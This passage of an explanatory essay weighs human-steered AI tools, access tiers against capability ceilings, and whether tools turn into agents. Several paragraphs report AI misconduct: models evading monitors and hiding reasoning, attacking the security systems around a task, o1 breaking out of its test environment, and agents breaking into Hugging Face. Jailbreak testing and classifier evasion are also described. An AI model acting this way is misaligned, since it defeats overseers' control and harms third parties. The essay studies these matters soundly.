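*Cyborgism* was written for a small group of experts. The Future of Life Foundation, which is separate from Aguirre's institute, took a related idea to a much larger audience. Its *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered researchers and builders $25,000 to $50,000 each to spend 12 weeks, starting in July 2025, working on tools to help people understand complex situations and act together. The Foundation argued that leaders who are disoriented or cannot coordinate may lead the world into catastrophe. In 2026 the research organisation Forethought published sketches of more such tools to encourage people to build them.

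The Foundation helped fund a bot that drafts Community Notes, the corrections that appear under misleading posts on the social network X. As nathanpmyoung describes in *World's First AI Community Note*, users request a note on a post, one language model searches the web, and another drafts a correction. Further checks test whether the linked page supports the draft and whether the post was sarcastic. People then vote on whether the note appears. The bot's notes received over 700,000 views in three weeks, although its developer still considered the bot mediocre at writing them.

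Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested their own AI note writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people had written on the same posts. On a scale of 0 to 100, politically neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about ten points higher, but right-leaning raters scored them only about one point higher. A smaller share of the AI notes won enough support to appear publicly (13%, against 18% for notes by people), probably partly because they usually arrived later and so collected fewer ratings.

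X has since made AI drafting routine. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's own staff, reports that the company's AI writer produced 52% of the notes shown in June 2026. A note still appears only if people who normally disagree approve it. But the AI writer generates several drafts, discards the weaker ones and later deletes notes that raters dislike, using models trained to predict what people will approve. This reverses the roles in Loom, since the machine does most of the pruning and people vote on what is left.

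Indicator, a news outlet, objected that AI writers were replacing the human community and that their choice of topics and languages reflected how their operators had set them up. Miller and colleagues described the AI notes as an addition to human work, and reported that the daily number of notes shown had risen by 86% in about a year. The two claims are compatible, because if the June share still held in September, when X measured the rise, notes by people had fallen by at least a tenth even as the total grew.

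In Kroner Dale, Narayanan and Megill's *Polis 2.0*, the public set more of the agenda. Over 1,000 Americans cast 87,317 votes on statements about AI. The organisers supplied about 150 initial statements, and participants wrote about 1,000 more.

The Foundation also supported research on whether chatbots steer the people who think with them. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses four deliberative polls as a standard for good influence. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses the issues in small groups, and pollsters measure how opinions change. For the study, 4,088 Americans each chatted with one of six leading models. Most discussed policies from the polls, while a control group discussed travel. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the chat had changed their views, and average opinions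 tended to move in the same direction as in the polls.

Deliberation had also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, while the chats left it about the same. The resemblance to the polls is reassuring about the kind of influence these models have, but they still influenced users who had asked only for a discussion. All six models shifted opinion in much the same way, so a user could not easily avoid the effect by switching models.

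### Keeping the tools from the wrong researchers

A rule that only people may set goals does not control which goals they choose. *Cyborgism* describes researchers who make AI more powerful as its main concern, because a tool that helps people think about alignment will probably help these researchers too. The essay calls this the weakest link in its plan.

Alignment research is wordy and philosophical, with little contact with experiment, while capabilities research advances largely by trial and error and gets quick results. A tool for exploring arguments might therefore help alignment research more. The paper encourages people to look for such tools but does not rely on finding them. It also warns that because capabilities researchers have so far managed without much insight into intelligence, better thinking might help them a great deal.

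Their first, mild suggestions were to give no public demonstrations of new tools and to avoid products that work well for anyone straight away. If these proved too weak, researchers should keep their code closed and restrict access to the tools. They should also be ready to abandon a line of work or close the whole project.

The essay predicts that such barriers will weaken as the methods improve. This is likely because better methods give rivals more reason to copy them. A rival laboratory gains little from a technique that saves its staff an hour a month. If the technique doubles their output, it is worth rebuilding the tool from rumours or hiring someone who knows how to use it, and the published results will make that clear. Secrecy also keeps the tool from alignment researchers outside the trusted circle, who are among its intended users. Loom was only ever partly secret. By the time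 readers were discussing the essay, an old and awkward version was open source and videos of the program were online, while the newer versions remained private.

Some people did not see this spread as a danger. Carter and Nielsen had hoped that better tools for thought would speed up AI, which would then produce still better tools, though they called the idea extremely speculative. Secrecy is hardly an option for public reasoning tools, because people are more likely to trust a fact-checking system they can inspect. X, for example, has released its note writer as open-source software.

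### After the gaps were filled

The plan depended on gaps in models' abilities that AI companies have since largely closed. Leading models can now work towards a goal for many hours. Alignment researchers who declined to fix these gaps in base models did not stop the companies from doing so. The essay had predicted that powerful agents would arrive unless people coordinated to prevent them, and the plan was mainly meant to get useful work done first.

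Loom can still run on a model trained as an agent, but the user's choices then matter less. Such training tends to make a model's continuations more alike, and eight nearly identical paragraphs give the user almost nothing to choose between. The model may also have acquired preferences of its own, which can bias every branch in the same direction. Researchers who want the original setup need a base model, but companies generally sell their best models only after the further training that the essay argues against.

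How much this matters depends on the task. A mathematician who asks for a proof of a stated theorem has already supplied the goal, and a computer can check the result, so little is lost if the model chooses how to prove it. In philosophy, policy or the early stages of research, people often discover what they want while they are thinking. Janus almost always expected the purpose of a text to change during the writing. If an agent works overnight from the first version of such a goal, it will make many of the choices that might have led its user to change the goal, and approving the finished work in the morning does not undo that loss.

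## The case for restricting access instead of capability

The companies that build the leading models train the most capable model they can, then decide who may use which of its abilities and under what safeguards. They do this instead of capping the model's abilities or keeping a person involved at every step. They argue that the danger of an ability depends on who uses it, so limits should vary by user rather than reduce what the model can do.

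### One ability, two kinds of user

Finding a security flaw in a web browser takes the same work whether the finder wants to fix it or exploit it. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it pointed out that requests that are beneficial when they come from security professionals and biologists could be dangerous when they come from someone else. A capability limit strict enough to stop attackers would also deny defenders the tool. If only one company adopted the limit, attackers could switch to another company's model.

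Anthropic's example from biology concerns adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into a patient's cells. The company tested whether several models could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Its strongest models did better than specialised protein programs, although nobody had explicitly trained them for this. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Because it apparently came with general biological reasoning, limiting that skill might also make the model worse at developing treatments.

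Another argument for restricting access in cybersecurity is about timing. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) holds that capable models should help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers do. Once a company has fixed a flaw and its customers have installed the fix, an attacker gains nothing by finding it. So a head start of a few months can have lasting value, provided that defenders use it to fix flaws, not just list them.

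This argument is weaker for viruses, because nobody can fix the human body's vulnerabilities overnight. In biology, the main reason to restrict access instead of capability is that a capability limit would delay treatments, but giving the wrong person access could cause irreversible damage.

### From a threshold to an access tier

The process starts with a capability threshold, which describes an ability that would call for stronger protection. Developers publish these thresholds in safety frameworks, their plans for managing severe risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, sets one threshold at models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. A higher threshold covers models that would let a well-funded team design new weapons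 without recruiting one of the few hundred specialists it would otherwise need.

Anthropic has another threshold for AI research. A model reaches it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably doubled the rate of progress. Suppose developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods in a year, which is a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would mean two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

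OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines "High" capability as the ability to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability as the ability to open new ones. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. If a model reaches one, a company body must accept a safety case before the model's general release.

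OpenAI considers a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule this out for Astra, a model still in development. That was enough to trigger precautions, which is sensible because it is easier for a test to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one.

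OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a test of building attacks from known flaws. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered two unknown flaws during the test. In tests led by human experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level.

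By then OpenAI had moved its work on Astra into isolated environments, strengthened the protection of the model's weights and begun monitoring its actions for signs of danger. It had also trained Astra to refuse harmful requests from customers and added classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for misuse. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

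However, an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why OpenAI looks for patterns across conversations instead of relying on refusals alone.

OpenAI used access tiers to restrict Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities. A small group of testers got them first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Ordinary customers received the model with tighter limits, and accounts that OpenAI considered high-risk received a version that refuses a wider range of requests. The release began on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning, with a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says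 as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to follow "in the coming days".

### Whether a threshold stops development

None of the three companies has committed to stop at a fixed level of capability. Anthropic came closest in 2023, when, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, its original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Even that pause would have ended once the protections were ready.

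Anthropic replaced this promise in February 2026. Its policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company does not commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its chance to do safety research and influence the outcome.

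Anthropic still makes two conditional promises to delay, both for models that cross the AI research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong protections and Anthropic's are worse. It has promised only to "strongly consider" a pause in a close race against careless competitors, where the pressure to skip precautions would be greatest.

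OpenAI's framework allows development at the Critical level only with safeguards, and OpenAI applied that condition to Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused one stage of training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It restarted a large run on 28 August. These costly delays are evidence that a threshold can change what a company does. But Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework now that its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

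### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic's release of its Mythos models shows how access restrictions change over time. In April 2026 the company judged that Claude Mythos Preview was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It kept the model from the public and started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access for defensive work. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, along with roughly 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic later invited about 150 others, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

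On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had gone from finding existing safeguards insufficient to releasing a public version. Anthropic said it had built better safeguards in the meantime. It offered the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, with the full set of safeguards, and as Claude Mythos 5, for Glasswing partners, with the cybersecurity safeguards removed.

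Classifiers check each request to Fable 5 for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation. If they detect any of these, the request goes to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user is told about the switch. Anthropic preferred this to a refusal because Opus 4.8 can still give a useful answer to most honest questions.

In early tests with the classifiers on, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of offensive cybersecurity tasks, though these tests did not include attempts to evade the safeguards. In a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses, participants spent more than 1,000 hours trying to evade them and found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many kinds of request. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one in a brief first test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks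 completely. It aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch users before they do much harm. It keeps business customers' traffic for 30 days partly for this purpose.

Most of the people the safeguards interrupted were almost certainly harmless. Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, counting both justified and unjustified interruptions. Suppose 10,000 users have one session each, safeguards interrupt 400 of them, and one of the 10,000 is malicious. At least 399 of the interrupted users are then honest. The average also masks large differences between professions, since an accountant might never trigger a biology classifier while a biologist would do so all day.

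Anthropic later temporarily suspended access to both models. Fable 5 returned at the start of July with a new classifier that could wrongly flag more requests, as Montti reported in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* (2026). According to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company then rewrote its biology classifier's rules, which by August had cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Most of the benefit went to people asking about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork, because Fable 5 still sent professionals' virology and toxicology questions to the weaker model. The researchers whom the limit affects most may therefore have seen little improvement.

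### Several ceilings on one product

Routing gives people who use the same model different limits. The table shows which model answers under the arrangements Anthropic described in June 2026. "Full model" means the model underlying both Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

| User | Cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry | Most other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| General customer | Opus 4.8 | Mostly Opus 4.8 | Full model |
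| Glasswing partner | Full model | Mostly Opus 4.8 | Full model |
| Approved biology researcher | Opus 4.8 | Full model | Full model |

For a general customer, this restriction works much like a capability limit on one subject. Anthropic's system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, states that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks because the classifiers are good at recognising them. The customer still has the stronger model for law, history or accounting. A limit built into the model could hardly be this selective, and it could not make an exception for one hospital or bank.

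The public's limit depends on the weaker fallback model, so it rises whenever the developer substitutes a better one. By August, Fable 5 was passing biology requests to the newer Opus 5. Companies keep improving their fallback models, so the limit will probably keep rising even if no one decides that the public should have more ability in biology. Developers could prevent this by testing each new fallback against a fixed standard and keeping the older model if the new one fails.

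### Rules for the model itself

Access tiers can keep an ability away from untrustworthy people, but they don't stop a model from exceeding a trustworthy user's instructions. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct addresses this problem by ranking human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026). Under the draft, Microsoft's models would have to accept being shut down, and would have to fail at a task rather than work around a rule.

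The ranking puts control ahead of capability when the two conflict, but it sets no maximum for capability. An extremely capable model could comply with the code by stopping when told to. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and intended a revised version to guide development from 2027, so the code's effect is still unknown.

OpenAI's tests of Astra suggest that training can change this kind of behaviour. The company gave its models very difficult hacking tasks and left a shortcut, which was to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried the shortcut in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra has more control over what its written reasoning reveals, and that it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. These abilities could help Astra hide bad behaviour,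 so its test results are weaker evidence that its behaviour has improved.

### Theft of the full model

People who favour a capability ceiling object that restricting access leaves the dangerous ability in the model. If the weights were stolen even once, classifiers and access tiers could no longer control how the thief used it. Anthropic's policy recommends that developers whose models could help design new weapons protect those models even against well-resourced thieves. This would probably require the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND.

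Anthropic promises that its own protections will be at least as strong as its existing standard, ASL-3. Since May 2025 that standard has not covered sophisticated insiders or employees working for a foreign state. The company reasoned that the danger then came mainly from many people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely to lead to this than a theft. That reasoning made sense when the concern was novices, but it is less convincing for Mythos 5, because Anthropic warns in its system card that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced groups. Such a group needs only one copy of the model, and may be able to recruit an insider to get it.

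Supporters of restricted access reply that developers can improve their security, and that a thief would still need expensive chips to run the model at scale. They can also point out that a capability limit at one company does not stop others from building models with similar abilities. This is a strong argument against a limit that only one company adopts, but if every developer accepted the same limit, there would be no model with these abilities to steal.

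### Who decides that the safeguards are good enough

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of its scaling policy, make the final decision about risk. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide. All of these people work for companies that earn money by releasing models. The Dukakis Institute, a think tank, objected that OpenAI wrote the "Critical" threshold, on its own scale, and did the assessment itself. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, found it very unclear what level of assurance against misuse would be enough.

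The companies can also change the rules by which they judge themselves. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and revised the AI research threshold twice after the February rewrite. It said the threshold had proved hard to define in measurable terms, which is believable, but an outsider cannot easily tell an honest correction from a convenient one. Responsibility inside a company may be unclear too. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI said the team remained (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

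In the companies' defence, they have published findings that count against them. OpenAI announced that Astra had reached its highest risk level, delayed parts of the model's development and disclosed that the model had become harder to monitor. Anthropic shares its full risk reports with at least 200 employees and protects those who report violations. It requires an outside review when a report on a model past the AI research threshold leaves out important information. A trust that helps oversee the company can request a review at other times. Reviewers may publish their disagreement but cannot block a release. Anthropic acknowledges in its own policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether a developer's safety arguments are adequate.

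### Honest users, chosen and unchosen

Restrictions also affect people who have done nothing wrong. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and long tasks unrelated to security. The system may ask a ChatGPT user to review a suspicious action before continuing, but it stops the task if the request came through another company's software.

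*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on Anthropic's system card, argues that these users should compare Fable 5 with what they would have had without it. Anthropic was never going to give everyone Mythos 5, so they would have had Opus for every request instead of about one in twenty. The advantage over a capability ceiling is even greater, because a ceiling would also deny approved researchers the full ability. This is a good answer for most customers, but it does little for a virologist without approval, who gets the weaker model for nearly everything that matters at work.

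Approval programmes are meant to help such people, but a company has to check each applicant, and Anthropic planned to begin its biology programme with a small number of researchers. Large institutions can usually document their security and purpose more easily than an independent researcher or a volunteer who maintains free software. Tools meant to extend people's thinking may therefore most benefit organisations that already have the most expertise and money. A capability ceiling would treat everyone alike, but only by withholding the extra capability from everyone, including the virologist and the volunteer.

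### The users inside the company

A developer's staff and systems work with a new model long before customers do. During one of OpenAI's internal tests in 2026, agents running on an unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No access tier could have prevented this, because no customer was involved. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have stopped the attack.

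OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to cover all training and testing in which its strongest models use tools. If the monitors detect a likely breach of an important security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The company estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computation it covers.

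Access tiers also do not slow AI research, because a company that withholds a model from the public can still use it to build the next one. For people who want a capability ceiling because progress is too fast, that internal use may be the most important one to limit. Anthropic's plans for models that cross its AI research threshold include complete logs of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and published risk reports. These measures would make an acceleration easier to notice but would not limit its speed.

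## The case that limited tools turn into agents

Bounded designs, human steering and access tiers all depend on limits staying in place. Some critics expect those limits to loosen. They argue that a tool becomes more useful when it can act, so its makers and users will keep giving it more to do until it is an agent. This argument developed between 2012 and 2016, before today's language models existed, and can now be compared with several years of events.

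### Google Maps as a model for AI

In 2012 the charity evaluator GiveWell was considering whether to recommend the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that worked on the dangers of superhuman AI. The Institute hoped to give such an AI goals compatible with human ones. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky argued that this approach would probably end in disaster even if 100 of the world's most able people had checked the theory. He suggested building AI that works like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best, leaving the driver free to ignore it.

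Karnofsky divided the work of such a system into two steps. The system first calculates which action would best serve some goal, given its data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool explains it and the alternatives to the user. Nearly all software separates these steps, so he expected programmers to be able to separate them in a system far more intelligent than any person.

Karnofsky also described how developers could let a tool improve itself but stop the process after a set number of rounds or at an "intelligence threshold", an early form of the capability ceiling. If the tool needed more data, it could list what people should collect and why. Once reviewers had found that some kinds of request were always sound, they could let the tool collect that data without approval. Karnofsky presented this as a safe convenience, but it also moves the tool a small step closer to being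 an agent, and his critics expected people to keep taking such steps.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Institute, replied that displaying a plan is harder than it sounds. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), he imagined a system that recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer. A doctor who asks why it works gets an answer that no human can check unaided. If the designers then insist on plans that people can understand, the system has to predict what its user will come to believe and choose its explanation accordingly, which means it is already selecting actions for their effect on a person. If it scores explanations by how well things turn out, it can rank a false one above a true one.

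Yudkowsky allowed that tool AI might still be the right proposal, but he rejected Karnofsky's view that giving advice is the natural form of software. A computer reallocates its memory without user approval, a car adjusts its own fuel mix, and a trading program places orders within microseconds. Programmers leave people out of these decisions because consulting them is more trouble than it is worth.

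A short post, *Tools want to become agents*, describes another way a tool could become an agent. Someone asks the tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources they control. The tool is one of those resources, and perhaps the most powerful, so the best plan may be to run it as an agent. This can happen even if the tool has no wish to escape, because a user who follows good advice will make the change.

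### The cost of waiting for a person

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on technology, turned these observations into a general prediction in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016, since updated). Gwern claimed that agents will outcompete tools economically because people are slow, and that agents will become more intelligent than tools. These claims need different evidence.

The economic claim rests on Amdahl's law, which a reader of *Cyborgism* raised against Loom. A slow human step limits the speed of the whole job, so the pressure to remove the person grows as the software improves. Suppose a program takes 99 minutes to analyse a contract and a lawyer takes one minute to approve the result. Removing the lawyer's step would save 1% of the time, but once the program needs only a minute, removing it would save half.

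Gwern's best example is "advanced chess", which people play with a computer's help. In the late 1990s grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the players mostly picked from moves the program suggested, and their choices still helped them win. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicking on the wrong square. People ended up preparing openings for the program to play.

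The human contribution to chess went from essential to harmful in about ten years. But chess suits the argument unusually well, because everybody agrees on what winning means and players soon find out who was right. A policy adviser or a philosopher may never find out. People also don't lose the right to choose a policy because machines have become better than them at choosing chess moves.

### What an agent can learn that a tool cannot

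Gwern's less obvious claim, about intelligence, is that a system able to choose what to look at, how long to compute and which experiment to run next should learn more from the same effort than one that takes whatever data people give it. This advantage would matter even if nobody were in a hurry.

Suppose researchers want to find the dose at which a drug becomes toxic, among 1,000 possible doses. If they test doses at random, they need about 1,000 tests to find the exact point. If they test the middle dose, then the middle of whichever half still contains the answer, and so on, they need only ten, because 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. In simple problems like this, choosing examples well can reduce the number needed to reach an error of size ε from roughly 1/ε to log(1/ε). Gwern pointed out that the advantage can be even greater when success is rare. A collection of random robot-arm movements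 may not include a single successful grip, in which case a system that only studies the collection cannot learn to grip anything. A system that controls the arm can try variations on the movements that almost worked.

AlphaGo went through both kinds of training. It first learned to predict moves from records of human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman after playing against itself and exploring positions that no human game contained.

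Gwern also gave a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can choose to only answer questions, so it can match any tool, and it does better whenever acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough experience to learn when not to act. It also covers only performance, and a buyer may care about other things. Gwern acknowledged that agents are harder to build and can need much more computation to train.

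The claim also counts several different things as actions. Gwern included attention, the mechanism by which a network weights the parts of its input by importance. Every leading language model uses attention, even one that only answers questions. A developer can also let a model choose how long to think, or which training examples to study, without giving it any power over the outside world. AlphaGo counts as a tool in Aguirre's scheme because his "autonomy" refers to what a finished system does, while Gwern's "agency" includes how it learned. Much of what makes agents intelligent is therefore compatible with a tool that people control. The conflict is sharpest where learning requires real experiments, such as running a laboratory or testing code on a live network, because the system then has to act on the outside world to learn.

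### The missile that steers itself

*Cyborgism*, which aims to keep the human as the only source of goals, uses a missile to illustrate why this is difficult. An engineer can make the missile hit its target more often by giving it a smoother shape or a more precise launcher, and these changes make it a better tool. But nobody can predict the wind exactly, so such changes can improve accuracy only up to a point. To improve it further, the engineer has to put a computer on board to correct the course.

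In an invented example, aiming errors scatter missiles by 30 metres and wind independently scatters them by 40, for a total of 50 metres (the square root of 30² + 40²). Perfect aim would reduce the total only to 40 metres. A missile that can detect its target and steer could remove most of the remaining scatter.

A person still picks the target, but the missile has taken over a small amount of goal-directed behaviour, and the same reasoning will apply to the next improvement. *Cyborgism* compares Wikipedia with ChatGPT. More accurate articles make Wikipedia more useful without making it more of an agent. ChatGPT is more useful partly because it does some of the user's work, such as finding and condensing information. Usefulness can therefore increase without agency in principle, but many of the improvements people want increase both.

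When a tool records its user's decisions, there is a further temptation to automate them. Each time a researcher prunes a branch in Loom, the choice could be used to train a program that prunes branches automatically. X's AI note writer already learns from raters' votes in a similar way.

Aguirre admits that pushing one of his three properties very hard tends to raise the others, which also supports the case that limited tools turn into agents. An assistant that works alone for a day will meet problems its makers did not foresee, so it needs wider knowledge and better judgement than one that stops to ask. This makes his scheme harder to apply over time, because a developer who promises to leave out one property has to keep resisting improvements that would bring it back.

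### From chat assistants to agents

Events since 2023 have largely gone the way Gwern's economic claim predicted. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the change at the company. Between 2023 and 2025, staff asked chatbots for short pieces of code and copied the answers into their editors. Coding agents then began to write and edit whole files. Agents now also run the code and hand hours of work to other agents, and the average engineer ships eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. In September 2026, Campbell reported Anthropic's estimate that Claude now "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work (*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026).

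Ordinary users have moved less far toward delegation. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reported that people used Claude to collaborate on a task in 57% of cases and to do the task for them in 43%. In January 2026, Anthropic reported shares of 52% and 45% for conversations on Claude.ai, its chat product. Collaboration thus remained more common than delegation on Claude.ai, even though full delegation had become much easier over the year. However, these figures count every conversation equally, and an agent that works all night may do more work than a hundred short chats.

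Companies spent heavily on training agents, and *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website for a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says they did so because users want agents. The page also argues that training models to be effective makes them more driven, whether or not developers intend it. Its example is o1, an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test. One case does not show how often this happens, but it fits the missile illustration, since a model rewarded for finishing hard tasks learns to deal with whatever is in the way.

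Gwern's claim about intelligence has a more mixed record. Today's models got their broad knowledge from pre-training on text that people had already written, which is how one trains a tool. But reinforcement learning has since produced a growing share of the gains in mathematics and programming.

### TasteVal and the choice of experiments

If agents learn more because they choose good experiments, it matters how well they choose. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. To test judgement separately from programming skill, it divided each project between two participants. A "Researcher" proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a "Coder", always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the programs and ran them on a single specialised chip. Each Researcher had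 up to 40 hours of chip time within 120 hours overall.

The Researcher could be a model or a person. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid them to read up on the field first. At least two experts attempted each problem, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. The best attempt became the standard. If that expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a level of performance and the model reached it in 20, the model scored 2.

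Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half the experimental computing of the best expert. Its average cost per attempt was $282, compared with $9,123 for the expert. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of the computing used, has doubled about every 15 months and shows no such acceleration.

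This is good evidence that a model can now do a job that supporters of augmentation usually reserve for the person, but it does not show that a model can run a research programme. Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the problem and, in the main test, a quick and reliable score. When they hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert standard to 0.54. Four problems are too few to rule out chance, however, and the experts had not faced this harder version. The strongest experts repeated experiments to check that small gains were not luck, but Fable 5.1 rarely did.

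The models also didn't invent any new components. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found that all of them tuned, combined or modified known methods. That is a real limit, but the human experts' submissions contained no inventions either.

TasteVal did not compare an agent with an equally capable tool, so it does not test Gwern's claim directly, but one of its side experiments is relevant to Karnofsky's proposal. Opus 4.8 had an efficiency of 0.80 when it both chose and ran the experiments, and 0.84 when a separate Coder ran them. The difference is well within chance, so separating the two roles did not measurably reduce the quality of the research. It did roughly double the cost. The Coder was also another AI, and a human team that insisted on running each experiment itself would have been far slower.

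Choosing the research question may be harder to automate. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. In August, Anthropic found that models were worse than human researchers at judging proposals for AI safety research. The human standard was uncertain, since researchers agreed with the benchmark's preferred proposal only about 77% of the time.

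It is also unclear how much these abilities speed up AI development as a whole. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it.

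### Choosing the slower machine

Gwern's prediction assumes that people will adopt whatever performs best, but they often don't. Chess tournaments ban computer help even though a phone can beat the world champion, because spectators want to watch people play. Aguirre points to larger examples, including limits on nuclear technology, space weapons and human bioengineering. Airliners still carry human pilots, although Gwern doubted whether the pilots make flying safer overall. Gwern conceded that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but thought "the pressure will always be there".

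These examples show that a better-performing technology does not always win, but they give less reason to think that people can easily hold back agents. A chess player who uses a computer spoils the game, and an airline cannot secretly fly without a pilot. By contrast, a company that lets an agent work overnight without supervision benefits at once, and its customers may never know. People are therefore best able to keep tools limited by choice where they value human involvement for its own sake, or where someone can see that it is missing.

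Liability could make the agent less attractive even to a buyer who cares only about money. Aguirre wants strict liability for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, so that their developers pay for harm even if they weren't careless. More limited systems would have a safe harbour. Suppose an agent saves $100 per job compared with a tool, but once in 10,000 jobs it causes $2 million of damage, an average of $200 per job. The agent looks cheaper if the victims bear that cost, but the tool is $100 cheaper per job if the developer has to pay it.

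According to this reply, agents would not be more profitable than tools if their owners had to pay for the harm they do. The reply does not address Gwern's claim about intelligence, and a sufficiently capable agent might save more than it costs in damages. Liability also works poorly for the largest harms, because no company could pay for a catastrophe and a court may not be able to trace the damage to a particular system.

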